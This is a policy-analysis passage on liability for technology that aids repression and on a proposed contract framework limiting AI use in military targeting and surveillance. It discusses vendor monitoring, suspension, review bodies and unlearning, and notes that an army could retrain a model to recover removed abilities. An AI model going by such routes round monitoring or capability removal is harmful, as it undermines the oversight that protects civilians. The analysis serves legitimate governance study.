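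A district court dismissed the case, but in 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed parts of it to proceed, according to the Daily Journal's *Supreme Court bars Falun Gong suit against Cisco under Alien Tort Statute* (2026). Under the appeals court's test, a company could be liable if its help had a substantial effect on the abuses and it knew that it was helping, even if it did not want them to happen.

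The difference between general supply and customised help matters to both parts of that test. A standard router carries everyone's traffic, and its maker can plausibly say it did not know what a particular buyer would do with it. A feature that recognises Falun Gong material contributes directly to finding believers, and an engineer can hardly build it without knowing whom it is for. The plaintiffs' case depended on customised help. Partners in Justice (2026) summarises their allegation that Cisco customised the technology knowing it would facilitate torture and other violence.

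Papers that leaked in 2008 showed that Cisco regarded the Golden Shield as a sales opportunity and had quoted a Chinese official who called Falun Gong an "evil cult". In *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco’s technology helped China persecute Falun Gong*, Sherman (2026) also describes a 2008 presentation in which Cisco claimed its products could identify over 90% of Falun Gong material on the web. These documents are strong evidence that Cisco's sales staff knew of the government's interest in Falun Gong, but weaker evidence of what the company delivered, since sales staff may overstate what a product can do.

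No jury will weigh them in this case, because the Supreme Court, which agreed to hear it in January 2026, ruled 6 to 3 on 23 June that the two laws do not allow claims for aiding and abetting. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026) explains that the ruling on the older law goes further, because courts may no longer create any new kind of claim under it. The court had left that possibility slightly open in 2004. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that the class of permissible new claims "is a null set". In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the court had shut out "virtually every future litigant" with a claim under international law.

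The justices therefore removed the claims to which the Ninth Circuit's distinction between ordinary products and knowing, substantial help applied, without rejecting the distinction itself. Victims of foreign governments have lost their most obvious way to sue in an American court. But export controls still apply, and the Texas judge who dismissed the Ukrainian victims' case against chipmakers did not accept that export law rules out negligence claims. The title of the Council on Foreign Relations article, which suggests that American companies may now aid repression abroad, is therefore too sweeping. Its author, David Scheffer, is a former American war crimes ambassador who had joined a brief for the plaintiffs.

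### A licence before the sale or a lawsuit after the harm

A European authority applying the current rules could have dealt with a sale like Cisco's much earlier. The routers alone would probably need no licence under Article 5, but a system designed to track believers through their internet use would fit the definition and might already be on the control list. The authority would need only to conclude that the customer might intend to use the system for repression, without waiting for a victim or proving that the product caused anyone's arrest.

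The people under surveillance have no part in licensing, which is its weakness. They usually don't know that a company has applied for a licence, and the authority may know little beyond what the exporter tells it. A government may also have commercial or diplomatic reasons to approve the sale. The regulation requires the government to consider human rights, which is weaker than a duty to refuse.

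Victims can bring a lawsuit themselves, and it can force a company to hand over internal documents. It also isn't limited to exports, so it could in principle cover hosted models and engineers' work. But it comes after the harm and can be slow. The Cisco case lasted 15 years and ended without a trial.

Companies and their executives can also face criminal prosecution in Europe. Human Rights Watch reports that a Paris court indicted four executives of the French surveillance company Amesys, later Nexa Technologies, in 2021 for complicity in torture in Libya and Egypt. The executives deny the charges, and the cases are still open. These sales also took place more than a decade ago.

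### Is awareness too vague?

Companies have objected to the European rule since the Commission first proposed it. SIPRI (2018) reported industry warnings that the wording would cause confusion and unintended side effects. GRIP (2022), a Belgian research institute, called the catch-all one of the most controversial parts of the reform and warned that its poorly defined human rights terms could create legal uncertainty. The law firm Hughes Hubbard wrote in *EU Commission Publishes New Guidelines on Scope of Catch-All Controls* that the broad definition also left exporters unsure which products it covered.

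The guidelines define "aware" fairly narrowly, as "positive knowledge" of the intended misuse, so knowing that misuse is possible is not enough. This is harder to establish than the American standard, which requires only awareness of a high probability. Industry's complaint now applies more strongly to the other terms. A sales manager can find out that a customer is a police force, but may struggle to judge whether its conduct amounts to "serious" violations. The guidelines refer exporters to findings by the United Nations, the EU and the Council of Europe, which helps mainly with notorious governments.

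The best reply to the vagueness objection is that tailoring a product leaves records, such as specifications, engineers' emails and training examples prepared for the customer's staff. Cisco's presentations are records of this kind. The red flags in the guidelines also cover work that leaves such records, including marketing a product for covert surveillance and supplying items to customise or configure a system known for abuse. A company that has done such work cannot easily claim it did not understand what the customer wanted.

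This reply is convincing for an integrator that trains a model on intercepted messages, or a vendor that sends engineers to help a spy agency, but much less convincing for the vendor of an unmodified general model. Cisco's customers allegedly needed specialised software to find Falun Gong material. An analyst could ask a language model, in one sentence, to flag every message that mentions the movement. The customer would then have done the customising without the vendor's help, and the only record may be a prompt that the vendor has agreed not to read.

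## A proposed contract rule that covers AI components

A vendor that never asks who will use its model, and has agreed not to read the prompts, will rarely find out that the model is part of a targeting pipeline. Alex Turner has drafted contract terms to address this. He publicly criticised Google's Pentagon deal and left Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, on 9 June 2026. His terms cover sales to armies, intelligence agencies and police forces, whether the vendor supplies a whole targeting system or only an AI component of one.

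Turner wrote the framework in March 2026, while trying to stop Google from accepting the Pentagon's lawful-use terms. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he describes it as a 25-page counteroffer that experts in military and surveillance law had praised. Google did not adopt it. He has since published a generic version for any company that sells both AI and cloud services.

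### What counts as contributing to a strike

Standard 1 of the framework forbids using the company's AI in any system that "selects and engages targets" unless a person has appropriate control over each engagement. It applies when the AI "performs or materially contributes to" selecting targets and directing force against them. Force includes non-lethal force by police, and targets include occupied buildings and infrastructure such as water treatment plants.

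Anthropic's weapons clause bans targeting software outright, but Standard 1 would let a model rank targets at step (d) of the sample pipeline if the officer at step (e) really decides. The standard also seems to cover the summaries at step (b), since they could materially affect which target the officer picks. Turner does not define "materially", and a vendor's lawyer might argue that the standard covers only models that contribute to both selecting targets and directing force. Turner anticipates such arguments by telling reviewers to treat ambiguous cases as covered.

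The company may not supply AI for a targeting system that it "knows or has substantial reason to believe" will fail the standard. Under American export rules, a seller who sees no red flag can generally rely on what its customer says. Turner's version instead requires the company to inquire before it signs any contract within the framework's scope, and again if credible information suggests a violation. The company counts as having known if it didn't ask further questions when a reasonable person would have. If the checks never turn up a problem in high-risk work, reviewers may decide that the checks need fixing.

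Integrators would have to accept the same terms and repeat them in every later contract. This improves on the EU's ban on re-export to Russia, which binds only the buyer who signs it, but the vendor would still have no direct contract with a company three sales away.

### When speed defeats human control

The person in control must be identifiable and legally accountable, and must form an independent judgment about the target and the risk to civilians. A system fails this requirement if its recommendations are too fast, too numerous or too complex for anyone to evaluate each one, "regardless of whether a human is nominally present".

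Anthropic's contractual ban on autonomous weapons lacks this distinction, so an officer clicking through a list would not have broken it. The distinction is hard to apply because whether the review was genuine cannot be judged from the number of strikes alone. At Maven's pace of about 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran, ten officers on duty around the clock would have had about 14 minutes for each target, while a hundred would have had nearly two and a half hours. The Pentagon has not published the staffing figures.

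Turner sets no minimum time. Reviewers would weigh the number of recommendations per officer, the time available for each decision, the quality of the information and the design of the interface in context. A fixed minimum would be easier to enforce, but an officer could meet it just by waiting. Because the standard is flexible, however, a customer can dispute almost any finding.

### Profiles built from bulk data

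Standard 2 forbids using the company's AI to produce profiles, risk scores or predictions about individuals from bulk data, unless specific facts already connect each person to something that justifies the scrutiny. Bulk data includes data bought from brokers, scraped from the internet or collected by accident.

OpenAI's Pentagon contract also mentions purchased data, but it prohibits only "deliberate" tracking of Americans, so an analyst could still search a million people's records for one foreign agent. Under Standard 2, the analyst would need an individual order from a judge for each American, and for anyone else on US soil, regardless of intention.

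Elsewhere the protection is weaker, but foreigners do get some. Turner organised a staff petition that asked only for the protection of Americans, and in Turner (2026), *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he says he regrets asking for so little. The framework prohibits making anyone, of any nationality, a subject of analysis solely because of religion, ethnicity or political expression. Before sustained analysis of a person begins, a human must also find grounds independent of the AI output that first flagged that person. Otherwise an agency could use a model's output to justify more use of the model.

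The main exception is for war zones, where an authorised military operation may use AI to identify people it did not already know about. Standard 1 applies if the operation then attacks them. The exception would therefore allow joining phone records at (a) to find enemy fighters.

Neither standard covers ordinary cloud services. If Microsoft had adopted the framework, it would have covered any AI that transcribed or analysed Unit 8200's intercepted calls, but not the storage of those calls, which was the main service at issue. Turner had a practical reason to exclude storage, since a cloud company cannot review every database it rents out.

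### Hosting, legal advice and audits

The framework ties sensitive work to places where the company can see what is happening.

| Where the model runs | What the company can do | Targeting or profiling of people? |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own cloud | Monitor use, update filters, suspend service | Allowed if it meets the standards |
| The customer's servers, with a permanent connection | The same, and send in staff with security clearances | Allowed if it meets the standards |
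| An isolated network | Refuse to renew a 12-month licence | Not allowed |

The company would have to be technically able to suspend a customer within 72 hours of having good reason to suspect a violation. It would not have to suspend a customer during a battle, and could restrict particular functions instead if a full suspension would endanger people. A customer that obstructs monitoring would lose service within 15 days.

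OpenAI claims full discretion over its whole safety stack. Turner would let the company loosen refusals and content filters for legitimate military needs after a normal review, but would give the monitoring tools stronger protection. This is a sensible compromise, because a model that refuses to discuss weapons is useless to an army, but a monitor that only records usage need not interfere with the army's work.

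If a contract permits all lawful use, the customer must show the company the legal memoranda explaining why its planned uses are lawful. A neutral auditor, acceptable to both sides, would check compliance. The customer must also notify the company before giving another government agency access, and a sensitive new user requires a new review. Most usage policies have no rule like this last one, but it matches the American export guidance that treats a change of user as a new transaction.

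### Reviewers who report but cannot block

A seven-member body inside the company would review contracts. At least four members would come from AI research and two from teams that work with government customers. The seventh would have other expertise, such as the law of war. The body would have ten working days to review a sensitive contract, with one possible extension of the same length.

The chief scientist or chief executive could overrule a negative finding but would have to explain why in writing. A yearly report to the company's AI employees would give the number of cases in which the reviewers still disagreed. Employees could ask about the status of their own project and decline to keep working on it if management had overruled the reviewers. The body's only binding power is over the monitoring tools, which nobody may remove or change without its approval.

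Management could abolish the body only after giving AI employees 30 days' notice and disclosing any unresolved findings. Turner designed this rule so that the body could not disappear as quietly as Google's 2018 pledge on weapons did.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has expressed doubts about such structures. He told his biographer, in an interview quoted in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, that even a company with a safety oversight board could not count on it "when it came to the crunch". He preferred to build trust and take part in decisions. He was describing DeepMind's early negotiations with Google, not this proposal. Turner replies that an executive who takes part in decisions faces the same pressure as a board, has company shares at stake and has no duty to report. His reply is fair, but it shows only that the board would be better than nothing.

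How much a yearly report would help depends on whether employees can make management face consequences for an embarrassing one. In 2018, employee protests led Google to leave Project Maven. In April 2026, more than 600 employees signed a letter against classified AI contracts, and Google signed such a contract anyway. Several employees have publicly said they resigned over the deal, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), but the deal remains in place. The public would see the report only if someone leaked it.

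The design also depends heavily on the chief scientist, who appoints and can remove the review body's members. Turner had hoped that Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, would run it, but Dean left in August to found a startup. When a chief scientist leaves, the framework passes their powers to the chair of the review body, so a departure would not end the reviews. However, the framework could not protect the reviews from a chief scientist who stayed and appointed friends.

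Turner also wants a company lawyer at every meeting so that the body's records are privileged, meaning that an opponent in court cannot demand them. The company could still choose to release them to show that it had taken care. This plan is optimistic, because a lawyer's presence does not automatically make a discussion privileged, and courts often refuse to let a company reveal the helpful part of a record while hiding the rest. If it worked, it would hurt plaintiffs like those in the Falun Gong case against Cisco, whose best evidence was the company's internal documents.

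### Code and plans that later feed a strike

Standard 1 exempts logistics, planning, communications, research, most cyber operations, and defences against incoming missiles. These exemptions keep reviewers from spending their time on matters such as maintenance schedules, but they also cover most of what a distant component does.

The summaries at (b) present the clearest conflict. They may contribute materially to choosing a target, but Turner also exempts intelligence analysis that "supports but does not replace" a human targeting decision. As long as the officer at (e) makes that decision, the exemption probably takes precedence. The summaries would then matter mainly to reviewers already examining the ranking at (d), as evidence of how good the officer's information was.

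Whether planning at (c) is exempt depends on the plan. The exemption refers to planning and "other non-targeting" work, which suggests that a supply plan is exempt and a plan listing which bridges to bomb first is not. However, the framework's summary puts planning among the contracts that clearly fall outside both standards and can go ahead before any review. A salesperson who labels a contract "planning" could therefore get it signed first, with review following within 15 working days.

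AI-written code is the largest gap. Research and development on autonomous systems is exempt unless it involves live use against real targets. A coding assistant could therefore write the database software at (a), or even the guidance software at (f), during development. When the army later uses that software, the vendor's AI is no longer running in it, so there is nothing to monitor under the hosting rules. The assistant arguably made a material contribution to the strike, but the research exemption probably applied when it wrote the code.

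Cyber operations raise a similar problem. An operation that only steals data is exempt if it carries no foreseeable risk of physical harm to anyone. Stealing a phone's location for a strike an hour later would normally fail that test. Copying a phone company's records is harder to judge, because they may be used in a strike that nobody has planned yet.

A better rule would cover the model's output as well as the model. The customer would promise not to put code or plans from the model into any system that fails Standard 1. The vendor could rarely trace the code, but if a leak or a court case revealed a breach, it would have clear grounds to end the contract. Turner's reviewers can already reopen an active contract when they receive new information, so they could act on that evidence.

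### Would a classified customer accept the audit?

The Pentagon almost certainly would have refused the framework. Turner agrees, and he also accepts that xAI would still have supplied a model. But he argues that Google could have walked away, and that an earlier show of independence might have brought OpenAI and Anthropic into a coalition. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic has since made walking away riskier.

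Several of the terms conflict with what defence customers want. Government contracts often require zero data retention, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. The company could still filter each request as it arrived, but it could not review a month of requests for a pattern. The Pentagon would also have to share legal advice that governments usually keep confidential. That advice is worth seeing, though it gives only the customer's view of the law. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, an essay on Substack, links the current interest in red lines to fear of an administration "limited only by its own judgment".

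To accommodate secrecy, Turner proposes that two or three reviewers hold top-secret clearances, read the classified details and give the others an unclassified summary. He claims that these summaries are the company's own work and that the government has no authority to classify them. That claim goes too far, because the government decides what counts as secret, and even the sentence "this system fails our standard" could reveal something about a secret programme. A reviewer who misjudged what was secret could face prosecution, which is presumably why Turner also promises these reviewers an outside lawyer.

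The terms would also have to be in the contract. Lawfare notes that the Pentagon's AI deals reportedly use "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the standard federal purchasing rules. Those rules provide default clauses and a process for settling disputes. Without them, a vendor has only the protections it negotiated, so a review body's finding would not by itself give the vendor the right to suspend service.

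Smaller customers are a more realistic prospect, since the framework also covers city police forces and foreign governments, many of which have far less power over a vendor than the Pentagon does. For classified work, customers might accept a public inspector more readily than a company's reviewers. Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off* proposes that legislators create independent technical bodies with security clearances to verify that contractual safeguards work in practice. One such body could inspect every vendor's systems, so a customer could not avoid inspection by switching vendors.

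### Removing abilities from a model

The company cannot monitor anything on isolated networks, so Turner would allow only task-specific models there, such as those for translation or reading scanned documents. Developers who make one from a general model would have to remove its other abilities through techniques such as unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge or skills.

This should work best for narrow tasks. A small speech-to-text model never had the ability to rank targets, so there is nothing to remove. Planning, which is also on Turner's list of suitable uses, is much harder. A model that can schedule fuel deliveries around bad roads and enemy fire uses much the same reasoning as one that schedules air strikes, so it may be impossible to remove one ability without damaging the other.

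Turner accepts that an army with a copy of the model could train it further and recover what the developers took out. He requires only that this be less worthwhile than getting a general model elsewhere. But general models are easy to get. DeepSeek's R1 is free to download, and Meta lets American and allied armed forces use Llama. Even weak removal could therefore pass his test, because nobody would bother to undo it. The rule would keep the company's own model out of targeting without reducing the army's ability to do it.

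### How Google and readers responded

Turner offered Dean the leadership of the review body over lunch on 17 March, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent the framework directly to Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, who asked him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Members of their teams seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. Turner never received an assessment, and reports of Google's deal with the Pentagon appeared on 27 April. This is Turner's account, and he acknowledges that there may have been a legitimate complication he did not know about.

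Google has defended the deal by saying that it provides "API access to our commercial models", meaning that customers send requests to a model without receiving a copy. Turner suspects that the model runs on isolated servers inside a military data centre. He infers this from the rules for classified networks and has no direct evidence. If he is right, his framework would forbid targeting altogether under an arrangement like Google's.

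Comments on his essay were mostly about his resignation, and most praised it. One commenter suggested that companies might do better to agree to the government's terms and then quietly fail to cooperate. Turner answered that Google had promised to adjust its filters and given up any veto, and that he could not think of anyone in its leadership who would try this. Another commenter argued that state agencies would get around any restriction they considered important enough. That may be true of the Pentagon, but it supports passing legislation more than it supports dropping contract terms.

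### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress proposed several laws in 2026 that would put similar limits on the Pentagon. The table draws on the Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, Responsible Statecraft, Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout*, The Debrief's *We Must Act Now*, and Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* and *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (both 2026).

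| Proposal | Sponsors | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons; no domestic mass surveillance; human judgment over autonomous weapons, with notice to Congress of any waiver |
| Gillibrand's bill | Gillibrand | Senior approval and notice to Congress for uses such as lethal targeting; a vote of Congress for fully autonomous weapons |
| HALO Act | Schiff | A commander's final say; records of how the military chose targets; preset areas, targets and times |
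| Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act | Coons, Reed | Human oversight and manual override until systems are reliable enough; no mass surveillance inside the US |
| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act | Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs | Human oversight or approval of lethal force; a non-AI check on AI-generated targets for five years |

These bills regulate the military as the user, so the number of companies between the model and the strike matters much less. If a commander has to approve every target, the duty is the same whether the list came from Claude, Grok or a spreadsheet. An amendment of 23 June, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), lists systems capable of "recommending" targets without meaningful human control among the risks of military AI. "Recommending" describes step (d) better than anything in OpenAI's contract.

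The non-AI check is the most specific idea, though it might not have saved the school in Minab. If officers had compared Maven's recommendation with the outdated database entry behind it, the two would have matched. The check would help only if it required a recent, independent source, such as new images that an analyst had examined.

The proposal that has advanced furthest is the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence policy bill, finished on 10 June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft largely follows the Coons–Reed bill. Commanders would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility", a phrase from a measure by Senator Mark Kelly described in Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). Systems would have to keep records of the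 data and logic behind each choice of target, and the Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. Such records could show what a language model contributed to a strike. The draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' bills.

The House committee's version mostly requires the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons, which President Trump had already ordered it to rewrite. Congress had not yet chosen between the versions on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged it to include strong limits in the final bill.

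Under Turner's framework, a company can retire a standard once Congress passes binding rules that are at least as strong and have independent enforcement. The Senate draft would probably not qualify, because it assigns testing of these systems to an office inside the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.
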